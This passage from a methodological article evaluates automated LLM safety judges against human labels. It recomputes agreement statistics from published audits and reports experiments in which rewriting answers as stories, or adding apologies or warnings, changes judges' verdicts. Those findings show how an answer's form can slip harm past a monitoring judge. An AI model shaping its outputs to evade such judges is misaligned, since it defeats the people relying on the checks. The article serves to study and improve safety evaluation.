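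The check doesn't show whether Gemini is good or bad at finding environment violations, because the random sample of 200 runs contained too few of them. If people flagged only one run, Gemini's measured sensitivity could only be 0% or 100%, and neither would be a reliable estimate. Using a different statistic wouldn't solve this problem. The researchers would have needed to add more runs with likely violations to the sample.

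A rare label doesn't explain the results for reading the wrong files either. Gemini's 96.5% agreement and kappa of 0.85 imply that about 86% of runs had the same label. A judge that gave every run that label would have agreed with people about 86% of the time, and Claude and DeepSeek both agreed 85% of the time. Their kappas of 0.08 and −0.01 correctly show that they were little or no better than a judge that ignored the runs, even though their percent agreement looks respectable.

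### The 21-judge study of "kappa deflation"

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, compared percent agreement with kappa for 21 judges from nine providers. The judges chose the better of two answers based on quality or correctness, not safety. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers with human preferences, every judge's kappa was 34 to 41 percentage points below its percent agreement. Norman and colleagues call this gap "kappa deflation" and warn that a judge with 85% agreement on MT-Bench has a kappa of only about 0.48.

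Subtracting the formula for kappa from percent agreement shows what the size of the gap should be:

percent agreement − kappa = (1 − percent agreement) × chance agreement / (1 − chance agreement)

The gap depends only on how often the raters disagree and how much agreement chance would produce. With two equally common labels, chance agreement is one half, so the gap equals the share of disagreements. With three equally common labels, chance agreement is one third, and the gap is half the share of disagreements. MT-Bench has three labels (first answer better, second answer better, or tie), and Norman and colleagues put its chance agreement at about one third. The other two benchmarks have two labels each. The table compares the gaps the formula predicts with the average gaps Norman and colleagues found.

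| Benchmark | Mean percent agreement | Predicted gap | Reported gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 83% | 8 points | 39 points |
| JudgeBench | 79% | 21 points | 24 points |
| RewardBench | 91% | 9 points | 10 points |

The formula works well for JudgeBench and RewardBench but fails badly for MT-Bench. With chance agreement of one third, 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.78, not 0.48.

The handling of ties probably explains much of the gap between 85% agreement and a kappa of 0.48. The percent agreement leaves out every pair that people called a tie, while the kappa appears to include those pairs. If so, a judge that picks a winner in a tied pair lowers its kappa but not its percent agreement. With chance agreement of one third, a kappa of 0.48 requires about 65% agreement across all pairs. Including ties would then account for about 20 of the 37 points between the two figures, and the correction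 for chance for about 17.

Balanced labels bring kappa's chance agreement close to its minimum, whereas Norman and colleagues explain the large gap on MT-Bench by arguing that balanced labels raise chance agreement. They are right that percent agreement alone can make a judge look better than it is, and that the size of this effect depends on the benchmark. But the 39-point figure isn't a good measure of the effect, and it shouldn't be applied to safety judging, which usually has two labels and no ties.

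They also recommend using a chance-corrected statistic as the main figure. This would improve on percent agreement for comparing judges on one fixed set of answers. But kappas from two models with different base rates aren't comparable, as Models A and B show.

### The case for balanced accuracy

Collot and colleagues argue that researchers should choose judges by balanced accuracy, which ranks them in the same order as Youden's J. They want a statistic that doesn't change with the base rate, gives the same result whichever label counts as positive, and gives equal weight to errors on harmful and harmless answers. Percent agreement and F1 both change with the base rate, and F1 also leaves out the harmless answers that the judge correctly passes.

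They reject kappa because of the prevalence paradox and because kappa measures consistency between two raters, which makes its correction for chance irrelevant when one set of labels is the truth. The second argument is weaker when the human labels are uncertain, as they were when the three experts agreed on only 65% of answers about the official narrative.

Their main example compares two judges on 1,000 answers with a base rate of 8.3%. The kappa and AC1 values in the table can be calculated from the published counts, but the comparison does not include them.

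| | More sensitive judge | More specific judge |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers: flagged / missed | 63 / 20 | 47 / 36 |
| Harmless answers: flagged / passed | 133 / 784 | 69 / 848 |
| Percent agreement | 84.7% | 89.5% |
| F1 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Kappa | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| AC1 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Youden's J | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Reported rate | 19.6% | 11.6% |

Collot and colleagues call the more sensitive judge better because it has the higher J, and say that choosing by percent agreement or F1 would have led to the wrong one. Choosing by kappa or AC1 would also have led to the more specific judge, whose reported rate is much closer to the true 8.3%. The more sensitive judge is therefore better only for some purposes, such as comparing models, which is the purpose Collot and colleagues have in mind. A higher J preserves more of the true gap between models.

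They also ran 100,000 simulations. In each one, they created three judges and five models whose true rates of harm were between 1% and 50%, and checked which statistic picked the judge that ranked the models most accurately.

| Statistic used to choose the judge | Picked the best judge | Average loss in ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 75.2% | 0.033 |
| Macro-F1 (average F1 for the two labels) | 70.7% | 0.049 |
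| Percent agreement | 67.5% | 0.067 |
| F1 | 61.7% | 0.094 |

Balanced accuracy had the smallest loss at every base rate in the simulation, and percent agreement became much worse as harm became rarer. The simulation didn't include kappa. It also drew each judge's sensitivity and false-alarm rate uniformly from 0 to 1, which is unrealistic because half of these judges would be worse than guessing. The results therefore mainly show that balanced accuracy is good at weeding out terrible judges. Most researchers instead have to choose between two decent judges, one that misses more harm and one that raises more false alarms.

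### Why a lower J can sometimes be better

For that choice, J leaves something out. Detecting a gap between two models depends on J, but also on how much their scores vary by chance. False alarms add to that variation. For a given true gap, and as long as the judge has the same error rates on both models, the number of answers needed from each model is roughly proportional to:

reported rate × (1 − reported rate) / J²

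When harm is rare, most flags can be false alarms, so a researcher may need fewer answers with a more specific judge, even if its J is lower. Suppose two models have true harm rates of 1% and 3%, and a researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The researcher would need about 13,800 answers from each model with the more sensitive judge from the example above, and about 12,700 with the more specific one. The two judges require the same number of answers at a base rate of about 7%, and above that the more sensitive judge requires fewer.

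An invented pair of judges shows that the difference can be much larger.

| | Judge with higher J | Judge with lower J |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Specificity | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Youden's J | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Answers needed per model, 1% against 3% | 8,100 | 2,400 |
| Answers needed per model, 40% against 42% | 19,000 | 21,200 |

The judge with the lower J needs less than a third as many answers as the other judge when the base rate is low, but slightly more when it is high.

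Collot and colleagues' second example has the same problem. One judge has a sensitivity of 0.25 and a specificity of 0.975, and the other has a sensitivity of 0.20 and a specificity of 1. They prefer the first judge because its J is 0.225 and the second's is 0.20. But at the example's base rate of 20%, the second judge would need about 25% fewer answers to detect the same difference, and it would need fewer at any base rate below about 60%.

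The best judge for a comparison therefore depends on how harmful the models are likely to be, which neither J nor any other single number includes. Specificity isn't the right statistic for choosing a judge either, because a judge that never flagged anything would have perfect specificity but could never detect a difference between models.

### Matching the statistic to the question

Most of these statistics are useful for something, and the trouble starts when a figure that answers one question is used for another.

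| Question | What to look at |
|---|---|
| How often will the judge's label match a person's on answers like these? | Percent agreement, next to the score of a judge that always gives the commoner label |
| Do two human raters agree about which answers are the exceptions? | Kappa, with the number of exceptions |
| How much of a true gap between two models will appear in their scores? | J or balanced accuracy, if the judge's error rates are the same on both |
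| How many answers does it take to detect that gap? | J together with the expected reported rate |
| How many harmful answers will the judge miss? | Sensitivity |
| How many flagged answers will be false alarms? | Share of flags that are correct, at the base rate of the model in question |
| Will the reported rate be too high or too low? | Sensitivity, specificity and the base rate |

AC1 and PABAK aren't in the table because they add little to percent agreement when harm is rare. They can show that human raters seldom disagreed, as in the check of whether answers were in the right language. But neither should be the main evidence that a safety judge works, because a judge that never flags anything can score almost perfectly on both.

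The safest course is to publish the full two-by-two table. Readers can compute every statistic discussed here from its four counts, but they usually can't recover the counts from one statistic. Suppose people label 10 of 100 answers harmful, and a judge agrees with them on 90 of the 100. The judge may have missed all ten, which gives a J of 0 and a reported rate of 0%. Or it may have caught all ten and raised ten false alarms, which gives a J of 0.89 and a reported rate of 20%.

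The counts also show how much evidence supports each figure. Claude Opus 4.7's sensitivity of 0.44 in the state-alignment study is based on 41 of the 200 answers, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.30 to 0.59. The total of 200 makes the estimate look more precise than it is.

Researchers should also say how they chose the answers. Adding extra harmful answers to the sample, as several of the safety benchmarks do, gives a better estimate of sensitivity. But it also changes percent agreement, kappa, AC1 and the share of flags that are correct, so those figures no longer apply to an ordinary test. Sensitivity and specificity can still apply if the added answers are typical of the harmful answers the judge will rate.

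Each graded model also needs its own table. Pooling the two conditions in the memory experiment would have hidden the fall in specificity when the agent's memory was switched on, because the combined figures of 91% agreement and 90% specificity look fine.

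## Audits that counted the harm judges missed, and audits that found false alarms

Most audits of automated judges don't publish a full two-by-two table, but readers can often rebuild one from the published percentages. Of six audits from 2025 and 2026, four found that the judge's errors were mostly missed problems, and two found that they were mostly false alarms. Some of the audits' headline figures make the judge look better than the counts do, because of how the researchers chose the sample or which total they divided by.

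### A sample chosen by the judge's own verdicts

In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) trained three small open models to refuse harmful requests, giving them easy examples before hard ones. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, flagged 23.5% of answers from models trained the standard way and 9.9% from models trained with the new method.

To check the judge, two of the researchers labeled 200 answers without knowing which model wrote them or what the judge had decided, then settled their disagreements. The judge matched the final labels on 93% of answers. In 13 of the 14 mismatches, the judge had passed an answer that the researchers considered harmful. Kumar and colleagues conclude that their reported rates are "mild under-estimates".

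But the sample didn't have the same mix of verdicts as the study's results. To avoid labeling mostly safe answers, the researchers picked 100 that the judge had flagged and 100 that it had passed.

| | Judge: harmful | Judge: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human: harmful | 99 | 13 | 112 |
| Human: harmless | 1 | 87 | 88 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 200 |

A sample like this shows how often a flag is right (99%) and how often a pass is wrong (13%), but it doesn't directly show the judge's sensitivity. In the new method's results, the judge passed about nine answers for every one it flagged, but the sample contains equal numbers of each. The sample therefore underrepresents passed answers, which contain all the missed harm.

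Reweighting corrects for this by giving each verdict the share it had in the real results:

estimated true rate = share of flags that are right × reported rate + share of passes that are wrong × (1 − reported rate)

If the judge reported a rate of 10%, the true rate would be 0.99 × 0.10 + 0.13 × 0.90 = 0.216, or about 22%, more than twice the reported rate. The judge would have caught only 46% of the harmful answers, compared with 88% in the unweighted table. Percent agreement would fall from 93% to 88%. Because the sample included only 100 passed answers, the 13% could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 21%, which puts the true rate between about 17% and 29%.

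That would be a substantial undercount. But the calculation assumes that 13% of passed answers are harmful whichever model wrote them, and the sample mixed three groups of models. One group had its safety guardrails removed and no new training, and the judge flagged about 85% of its answers. Passed answers from those models are probably harmful more often than passed answers from a model that usually refuses.

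One could instead assume that the judge misses the same share of harmful answers from every model. If the three groups get equal weight, the judge misses about 17% of harmful answers and has a false-alarm rate of 0.7%. The two assumptions lead to opposite conclusions about the new method.

| | Standard training | New method | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported by the judge | 23.5% | 9.9% | 13.6 points |
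| If 13% of passed answers are harmful | 33.2% | 21.5% | 11.7 points |
| If the judge misses 17% of harmful answers | 27.6% | 11.1% | 16.5 points |

Kumar and colleagues argue that their reported improvement is, if anything, too small, because standard training left more harmful answers for the judge to miss. They are right if the judge misses a fixed share of harmful answers. But if a fixed share of the answers the judge passes are harmful, the real improvement is smaller than reported.

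There is some evidence against each assumption. On one set of requests, the judge flagged 0.3% of answers from one model trained with the new method. A fixed 13% would mean that this model's true rate was about 13% and that the judge missed nearly all of the harm, which is hard to believe. But the judge, GPT-4o-mini, also selected the training examples. Training may have taught the models to avoid the kinds of harm it recognizes but not the kinds it misses, so its misses would make up a larger share of the remaining harm. Separate human labels for each training method would help settle this, but the published counts combine all three groups.

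The sample also makes it harder to tell which judge is best. GPT-4o-mini had the highest agreement of the four judges, ahead of Claude Haiku 4.5 (91%), Llama Guard 2 (84.5%) and Claude Sonnet 5 (82%). But GPT-4o-mini makes most of its mistakes on answers that it passes, and the sample has too few of those answers. GPT-4o-mini leads Haiku by only two points, so Haiku could score higher in a sample with the real mix of verdicts.

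### A miss rate divided by the wrong total

Said and Sani (2025), in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus on 60 harmful requests based on threats in West Africa, such as local fraud schemes and homemade guns. They wrote each request in four time frames in both English and Hausa, which produced 1,440 answers. Their judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, flagged 64.8% of them.

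Two experts labeled a random sample of 270 answers, and the judge matched their labels on 234, or 86.7%. Said and Sani report a false positive rate of 3.7% and a false negative rate of 9.6%. They take the second figure to mean that the judge missed one in ten violations, but the 26 missed violations they count are 9.6% of all 270 answers, not of the harmful answers.

The published figures are enough to rebuild the table. The two percentages give 10 false alarms and 26 misses. Since 94.4% of the judge's flags were right, the judge caught between 167 and 170 harmful answers, and only 167 fits the published kappa of 0.692.

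| | Judge: harmful | Judge: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human: harmful | 167 | 26 | 193 |
| Human: harmless | 10 | 67 | 77 |
| Total | 177 | 93 | 270 |

The judge missed 26 of 193 harmful answers (13.5%) and flagged 10 of 77 harmless ones (13.0%). It was about as likely to flag a harmless answer as to miss a harmful one, although the paper describes it as rarely too strict. Misses outnumber false alarms mainly because 71% of the answers were harmful.

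Said and Sani describe the 0.692 as agreement between the two experts. Since it equals the kappa between the judge and the human labels to three decimal places, it probably measures that instead. If so, they don't report how often the experts agreed.

They also treat their reported rates as lower bounds. This is reasonable for the study as a whole, where the reconstructed error rates imply a true rate of about 70%. But the reported rates may not be lower bounds for the safest combinations of model and wording, because at these error rates the judge overcounts harm whenever the true rate is below about 49%. For example, the judge flagged 23% of Claude's answers to Hausa requests about the future, but the error rates imply a true rate of about 14%.

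A second check tested for favoritism, since the judge and one of the graded models are both from Google's Gemini family. GPT-4o rejudged 150 answers and rated 18% of Gemini 3 Pro's answers safe, while the original judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had rated 26% safe. Said and Sani call this a kinship bias. If the 150 answers were split evenly among the three models, as the percentages suggest, the difference is four answers, which is too few to rule out chance even if every disagreement went the same way.

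### A strict score with a lenient verdict

In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) studied sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, in 8,830 answers from eight Gemini models, with Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview as the judge. Five people rated 73 of the answers, and the judge agreed with their consensus on 70, or 95.9%. It raised no false alarms but missed 3 of the 9 answers that the raters considered sycophantic.

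A judge that never flagged anything would have agreed with people on 64 of the 73 answers, or 88%. Only nine answers were sycophantic, so the judge's true sensitivity, measured at 67%, could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 88%. The sample also favored answers on which the judge's repeated votes had differed, so the judge's miss rate may be higher in the sample than in the full set. The raters weren't independent, since one was Keough and three were family members. Keough discloses this and treats the exercise only as a consistency check.

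The judge scored each answer from 1 to 5 on sycophancy, and separately on whether the model had refused the request, but it missed sycophantic answers because its final verdict used only the refusal score. When a user asked for praise and the model flattered them, there was often nothing harmful to refuse, so the answer could pass however sycophantic it was.

In one example, a user claimed to have invented a color called "Blellow" and asked the model to say it was a breakthrough. The model agreed and called the user a visionary. The judge gave this answer the maximum sycophancy score of 5 and still passed it.

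The judge's sycophancy scores were on average 0.45 points higher than the human raters', so it was stricter than people on the scale, but its verdicts were more lenient. Its final verdict flagged about 4% of all answers, whereas flagging every answer with a sycophancy score of 3 or more would have given about 23%. The same model produced both the scores and the verdicts, so the choice of score and cut-off alone changed the reported rate by a factor of five.

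### A release gate disconnected from its judge

In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. Most of the problems they looked for were ordering mistakes, such as adding items the customer hadn't asked for. A few concerned safety, such as mishandling an allergy a customer mentions halfway through.

Zhang and colleagues compared an automated release gate with human review of complete test conversations. In one batch, reviewers found nine recurring problems and the gate caught two of them, or 22% (95% confidence interval, 6% to 55%). In a batch of 100 conversations, reviewers confirmed 23 defects and the gate flagged none. Across several pooled batches, the gate caught about 18%, the "one in five" of the paper's title. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a rough estimate because reviewers counted recurring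 problems in some batches and individual defects in others.

The low figure mostly reflects how the company built the gate. The gate failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed rule. It didn't use the judge's quality scores.

The judge noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations. Of these notes, 114 described a problem with the cart or with confirming an order. The judge scored 113 of them under "brand voice", because the only other categories in its rubric were customer intent and personalization. None of the 125 notes caused the gate to fail a conversation, and no statistical correction can recover the true defect rate from a gate that reports zero defects.

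Zhang and colleagues propose adding the missing categories and letting a defect in any of them fail a conversation. This would probably catch more defects, but it could also produce many false alarms. When two people independently labeled 80 test conversations, one found defects in 15 (19%) and the other in 9 (11%). The judge wrote notes about 57% of the conversations it reviewed. If those conversations were similar to the test set, at least two thirds of the notes would be false alarms by either person's labels. The true share could be lower, because each person probably missed some real defects.

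### A mental-health judge with few misses and many false alarms

In the mental-health audit, the judge caught nearly everything that experts considered harmful but flagged more than half of what they considered harmless. *MHSafeEval* (Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) had language models act as counselors for simulated clients and used GPT-4o-mini to score the conversations for harm. Two experts independently labeled 100 of the conversations without seeing the judge's scores. The comparisons leave out conversations on which an expert was neutral. The last column counts a conversation as harmful only if both experts did.

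| | Expert A | Expert B | Both experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful: flagged / missed | 75 / 7 | 63 / 4 | 59 / 3 |
| Harmless: flagged / passed | 5 / 4 | 14 / 9 | 16 / 8 |
| Percent agreement | 86.8% | 80.0% | 77.9% |
| Agreement if the judge flagged everything | 90.1% | 74.4% | 72.1% |
| Sensitivity | 91.5% | 94.0% | 95.2% |
| Specificity | 44.4% | 39.1% | 33.3% |
| Kappa | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.34 |

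Lee and colleagues report sensitivity and kappa but not specificity, and they describe the judge's alignment with the experts as strong. But a judge that flagged every conversation would have had perfect sensitivity and agreed with Expert A more often than GPT-4o-mini did. The low kappas are a better guide to alignment. They aren't just a side effect of one label being common, because the judge's Youden's J is also low, between 0.28 and 0.36.

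The experts didn't always agree about what was harmless. Of the 24 conversations counted as harmless in the last column, Expert A had called at least 15 harmful. So in some of the judge's 16 false alarms there, its rating matched Expert A's and differed only from the other expert's.

The cut-off probably explains many of the rest. The judge rated severity from 1 to 5, and the study counted any rating of 2 or higher as a clinically significant failure, although the scale labels level 2 "Minimal Concern". In one level 2 example, a client says coworkers are deliberately leaving them out of meetings, and the counselor calls exclusion painful but gently suggests other possible explanations. This example comes from one of the three kinds of harm on which the experts agreed least.

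False alarms distort this study's results more than usual because it searched for failures. If the judge found no harm in a conversation, the system revised its approach and tried again, up to five times, stopping once the judge gave a score of 2 or more. Suppose a counselor never said anything harmful and the judge wrongly flagged each attempt with a probability of 56%, its false-alarm rate against Expert A. The chance of at least one flag in five independent attempts would be 1 − 0.44⁵, or about 98%. The study reported failure rates from 91% to nearly 100%.

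The experts considered most of the sampled conversations harmful, so this doesn't mean that the reported failures are mostly false. The 56% also comes from only nine conversations, and repeated attempts on the same client aren't independent. But with a judge this strict, a dangerous counselor and a mostly harmless one could both have failure rates near 100%.

The judge's reliability may also differ between counselors. When Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite rejudged the conversations, it agreed with GPT-4o-mini on 62% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's turns but only 41% of Llama 3.1's. Without human labels for each counselor, it's unclear which judge was closer to the experts on either.

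### A school product with 24 correct flags in 4,002

False alarms were a bigger problem for MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for teachers and students. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's 21 automated judges, each of which looks for one kind of failure, such as discriminatory framing, factual errors or cut-off answers. Analysts review the flags and decide whether the product needs to change. When a second model rechecked 140,000 flags from six months of evaluations, it confirmed only 6% of them.

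The team then changed the judges in three ways. They chose a model for each judge separately. They had most judges assess an answer up to five times and flag it only if it failed every time. They also softened most of the rubrics, for example by telling a judge to pass an answer if the violation was debatable or affected only a small part of it. They compared the old and new versions on 2,482 synthetic test cases, or about 52,000 verdicts across the 21 judges.

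| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 4,002 | 88 |
| Correct flags | 24 | 43 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 0.6% | 48.9% |
| False alarms per 1,000 verdicts | 76 | 0.9 |

The old judges' specificity was about 92%, but nearly all of their flags were wrong because real failures were so rare. Only 43 were confirmed in 52,000 verdicts.

The old judges also missed real failures. The new ones correctly flagged 43 and the old ones only 24, so the old ones must have missed at least 19 of the 43. At least 30 of the 43 were malformed or cut-off answers, so most of the correct flags had little to do with harm. The judges for those two problems had switched from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to GPT-5.4, which may explain the improvement.

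Requiring several runs of a judge to agree before flagging an answer reduces false alarms, but it can also miss real problems. If the runs were independent and each wrongly flagged an answer 10% of the time, three runs would all flag it only 0.1% of the time. But if each run caught a subtle failure 70% of the time, all three would catch it only 34% of the time. Runs of the same model tend to repeat the same mistakes, so both effects would be smaller in practice.

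To check whether the new judges were too lenient, Rohlfs and colleagues wrote 570 examples of severe failures, and the new judges caught all of them. Before the changes, the individual judges had caught between 73% and 100%. But human reviewers had removed any borderline cases, so the test can't show whether softer rubrics made the judges miss milder failures. The main test set can't show this either, because the team labeled only the flags, not the thousands of answers that every judge passed.

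### Why some judges miss harm and others flag too much

The direction of error can change even when the judge model stays the same. GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both the safety-training study and the mental-health study. It wrongly flagged one of 88 harmless answers in the first study, and between 56% and 67% of the conversations that experts considered harmless in the second. The studies used different definitions of harm, different cut-offs and different answers.

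The base rate matters too, as it did for Models A and B. If MagicSchool used the judge from the Hausa study, with the same error rates, and one answer in a thousand were a real failure, only about 0.7% of the judge's flags would be correct, almost the same as for MagicSchool's old judges. Yet in the Hausa study, the same judge undercounted harm. Tests that use attacks tend to have high base rates, so they are more likely to find missed harm, while companies that monitor ordinary use are more likely to complain about false alarms.

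How a judge labels answers in the middle of the scale depends on the rubric and the cut-off. MagicSchool used softened rubrics that required judges to pass debatable cases, while the mental-health study counted even minimal concerns as harmful. If the same model judged the same mildly harmful answers under both approaches, it would tend to miss harm under the first and raise false alarms under the second. A rubric can also omit a problem, as the ordering agent's rubric did with cart errors.

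How researchers check a judge also affects which errors they find. Rohlfs and colleagues mainly examined flags, so they could find false alarms but not harm that every judge passed. Zhang and colleagues counted how many human-found defects the gate caught, a method that can reveal misses but not false alarms. Neither approach shows whether the judge's total is too high or too low.

Judges are more likely to miss subtle harm under almost any rubric. Said and Sani describe the 26 violations their judge missed as subtle, and many of the harmful answers in their study presented usable instructions as history or refused first and then helped anyway. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for language models that moderate content, gives a simpler example. OLMo-2-7B, which raised few false alarms, passed a statement that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools. The statement is plainly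 discriminatory but contains no slur. The benchmark also gives an example of the opposite mistake, in which a model flagged a harmless statement someone had made about themselves. A judge that relied too much on wording and too little on meaning could make both mistakes.

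## How a model's writing style changes what the judge sees

Models differ in the length, tone and formatting of their answers as well as in what they reveal. One may open its refusals with an apology, another may decline in a single sentence, and a third may attach warnings to almost everything. These habits don't make an answer harmful or harmless, but a judge may have learned to treat some of them as signs of safety. For example, an apology usually accompanies a safe answer, because models commonly apologize when they refuse.

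An extreme case shows how a judge could rely on this shortcut and still do well in a check against human labels. Suppose a judge passes every answer that contains an apology and flags the rest. Researchers check it on 100 harmful answers, 5 of which contain an apology, and 100 harmless ones, 80 of which do. The judge matches the human labels on 95 + 80 = 175 of the 200 answers, or 87.5%. They then use it on a model that apologizes in only 20 of 100 harmless answers. If nothing else changes, agreement falls to 57.5%, and the judge flags 80% of the harmless answers. Chao and colleagues tested keyword rules that work in much the same way, and the rate of harm measured with those rules was twice the true rate.

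Many features of style besides apologies affect how language models judge answers. To measure these effects, researchers have to change an answer's style and keep its content the same.

### The same answers in three styles

In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested how writing style affects judges, using 100 of the JailbreakBench answers that Chao and colleagues had used to compare judges. Half of the answers were harmful and half were harmless. They had a small language model, Mistral Nemo, rewrite each answer as a bulleted list, as a formal news report and as a story, with instructions to keep the meaning, the keywords and the information. New human labels for the rewritten answers matched the original labels at least 99% of the time. The table shows how often four judges missed harmful answers and flagged harmless ones in each style.

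| Judge | Misses: original | Misses: list | Misses: news | Misses: story | False alarms: original | False alarms: story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 14% | 24% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 48% | 52% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 2% | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |

The HarmBench classifier's miss rate rose from 12% to 36% when the harmful answers were presented as stories. Those 12 extra misses among 50 answers are unlikely to be chance. WildGuard's increase, from one miss to six, could more easily be chance.

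Three of the judges also raised fewer false alarms on stories, so they were more lenient with both harmful and harmless answers. Llama Guard 3 became slightly stricter. Half the answers in every version are harmful, but the HarmBench classifier would flag 55% of the originals and 39% of the stories, while Llama Guard 3 would flag 54% and 58%. If two models were equally harmful but only one wrote in the story style, that model would therefore look 16 percentage points less harmful under the HarmBench classifier and 4 points more harmful under Llama Guard 3.

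Few models answer dangerous requests with a story unless asked to, so the effects of the story format are probably larger than those of ordinary differences in style. Lists and news reports are more realistic. The list format changed each judge's number of misses by at most one, and the news format had a noticeable effect only on the HarmBench classifier.

Rewriting the answers as stories may also have made them less harmful. In one example, a numbered list of ways to infiltrate a government agency becomes ornate prose about wolves and shadows. People still labeled the stories harmful, but a yes-or-no label can't show whether the harm became less severe. Some of the extra misses could come from lower severity, since judges miss milder harm more often in any style.

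### Apologies and other habits

In *Safer or Luckier*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) instead asked 11 language models to judge which of two answers to the same request was safer, or to call a tie. They used 2,303 pairs of answers to 576 prompts about subjects such as misinformation and self-harm. They then changed one feature at a time by adding an apologetic opening, a citation or a closing offer of more help, lengthening an answer without changing its meaning, or swapping the order of the two answers.

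In the first test, judges compared each answer with a copy that had one feature added, so the right verdict was always a tie. Net preference was the altered copy's share of wins minus the original's. When the added feature was an apology, the net preference for the altered copy was about 98% for GPT-4 Turbo, 83% for GPT-4o and 67% for Claude 3 Haiku. Command R had a net preference of 49% for the version without the apology, and Command R Plus was almost neutral.

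The 98% figure is for choices between two nearly identical answers, where the judge had nothing else to base its decision on. In a second test, which is closer to real use, the answers came from two different models, and the apology was added to every answer from one of them. This shifted that model's share of wins by at most 15 percentage points, again for GPT-4 Turbo. The effect would usually be smaller in practice, since real models don't apologize in every answer. If one model's apology rate were 40 percentage points higher than another's, and the effect were proportional, the shift would be about 6 points. That could still reverse the ranking of two models that are about equally safe.

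The added opening also resembled the start of a refusal, so some judges may have taken it as evidence that the model had declined, not just as politeness. The other style changes had smaller effects. Greater length and a closing offer of help shifted the results by no more than about 2 points, and a citation reduced a model's share of wins by up to 8 points. The order of the answers had the largest effect, up to 29 points, but order isn't a matter of style and can't affect a judge that sees one answer at a time.

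A judge's agreement with people did not reliably predict how it would respond to an apology. Llama 3 70B had the highest agreement of the 11 judges, at 71%, but it also had a net preference of 66% for apologetic copies. Command R Plus barely responded to apologies, yet its agreement was only 62%, tied for the lowest.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also tested panels of judges that decide by majority vote. The best panel combined three models, two of which favored answers in opposite positions. It was more robust than most single judges, but apologies still affected its decisions.

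### What researchers have tested on newer judges

The judges in both experiments are now old. In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested several newer ones, including Llama Guard 4, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b and Claude Haiku 4.5, along with the older GPT-4o-mini. They added fixed text around 600 JailbreakBench answers without changing the answers themselves. For most judges, they also submitted identical answers several times to measure how often the verdict changes by chance.

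Adding text that changed only a response's tone, such as a disclaimer, reversed 2.1% of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts and 1.7% of Llama Guard 4's. It reversed 0.6% or less of the other language-model judges' correct verdicts, about what chance variation would produce. Additions that also made a new claim had roughly three times the effect on GPT-4o-mini and Llama Guard 4, but these are closer to an attack than to an ordinary writing habit.

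A warning can also make a judge stricter. When the harmful answers ended with a warning that the information was dangerous, Llama Guard 4 flagged 16 that it had missed without the warning, and still flagged all the ones it had caught without it. A model that attaches warnings to harmful answers could therefore look either safer or more dangerous than it is, depending on the judge and the wording of the warning.

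The same added text can also change a judge's verdicts on one model's answers much more often than on another's. In the case with the largest effect, GPT-4o-mini reversed its verdict on 39% of the harmful answers from Vicuna-13B, a small open model, but on only 8% of those from GPT-4. Someone who had checked the judge only on GPT-4's answers would have thought it fairly robust. A shorter prompt that told GPT-4o-mini to ignore tone and grade only actionable content reduced its overall reversal rate in this case from about 20% to under 2%.

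These results are reassuring about tone, but limited. Zhou and colleagues didn't test frontier models as judges, or the three judges that missed more harm when answers were turned into stories (the HarmBench classifier, ShieldGemma and WildGuard). They also added text to answers without rewriting them, whereas two real models' answers differ in every sentence. The answers came from four models at least two generations old, and a length limit cut off about 60% of the answers mid-sentence. It is still unclear how well newer judges handle the long, structured answers of current models.

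### Evidence that judges are stable across languages

Translation changes every word of an answer, so a judge that relied heavily on surface features should struggle with translated answers. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* provides some evidence that a recent judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, does not. The judge and a human annotator agreed on whether an answer was unsafe with a Cohen's kappa of 0.92 for the English group, 0.82 for Chinese and 0.81 for a mixture of the two languages. Their kappa on whether the model had refused was 0.95, 0.93 and 0.85, respectively.

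These kappas are all high, and the paper calls the judge's reliability stable, but the sample had only 75 English answers and 55 in each of the other groups. If a third of the answers in each group were harmful, the first set of kappas would mean about three disagreements in English and four or five in each of the others. Counts this small could occur if the judge's error rate were the same in every language or if it were twice as high outside English.

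The experiment also varied the requests rather than the answers. Five models received each request in its original wording, as a paraphrase, in Chinese, in mixed language and as an indirect question, and each answered in its own style. The judge handled the resulting answers. This is useful to know for a benchmark that rephrases its requests, but the experiment didn't test how the judge would rate the same answer written in a different style.

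In a cross-check, two judges flagged almost the same number of answers as unsafe but often disagreed about which ones. GPT-4o relabeled 250 of the answers, spread evenly across the five models and five kinds of request, and matched Claude's verdict on unsafe content 95.2% of the time. One judge flagged 21 answers and the other 19. These figures imply that both judges flagged only 14 of the 26 answers that at least one of them flagged.

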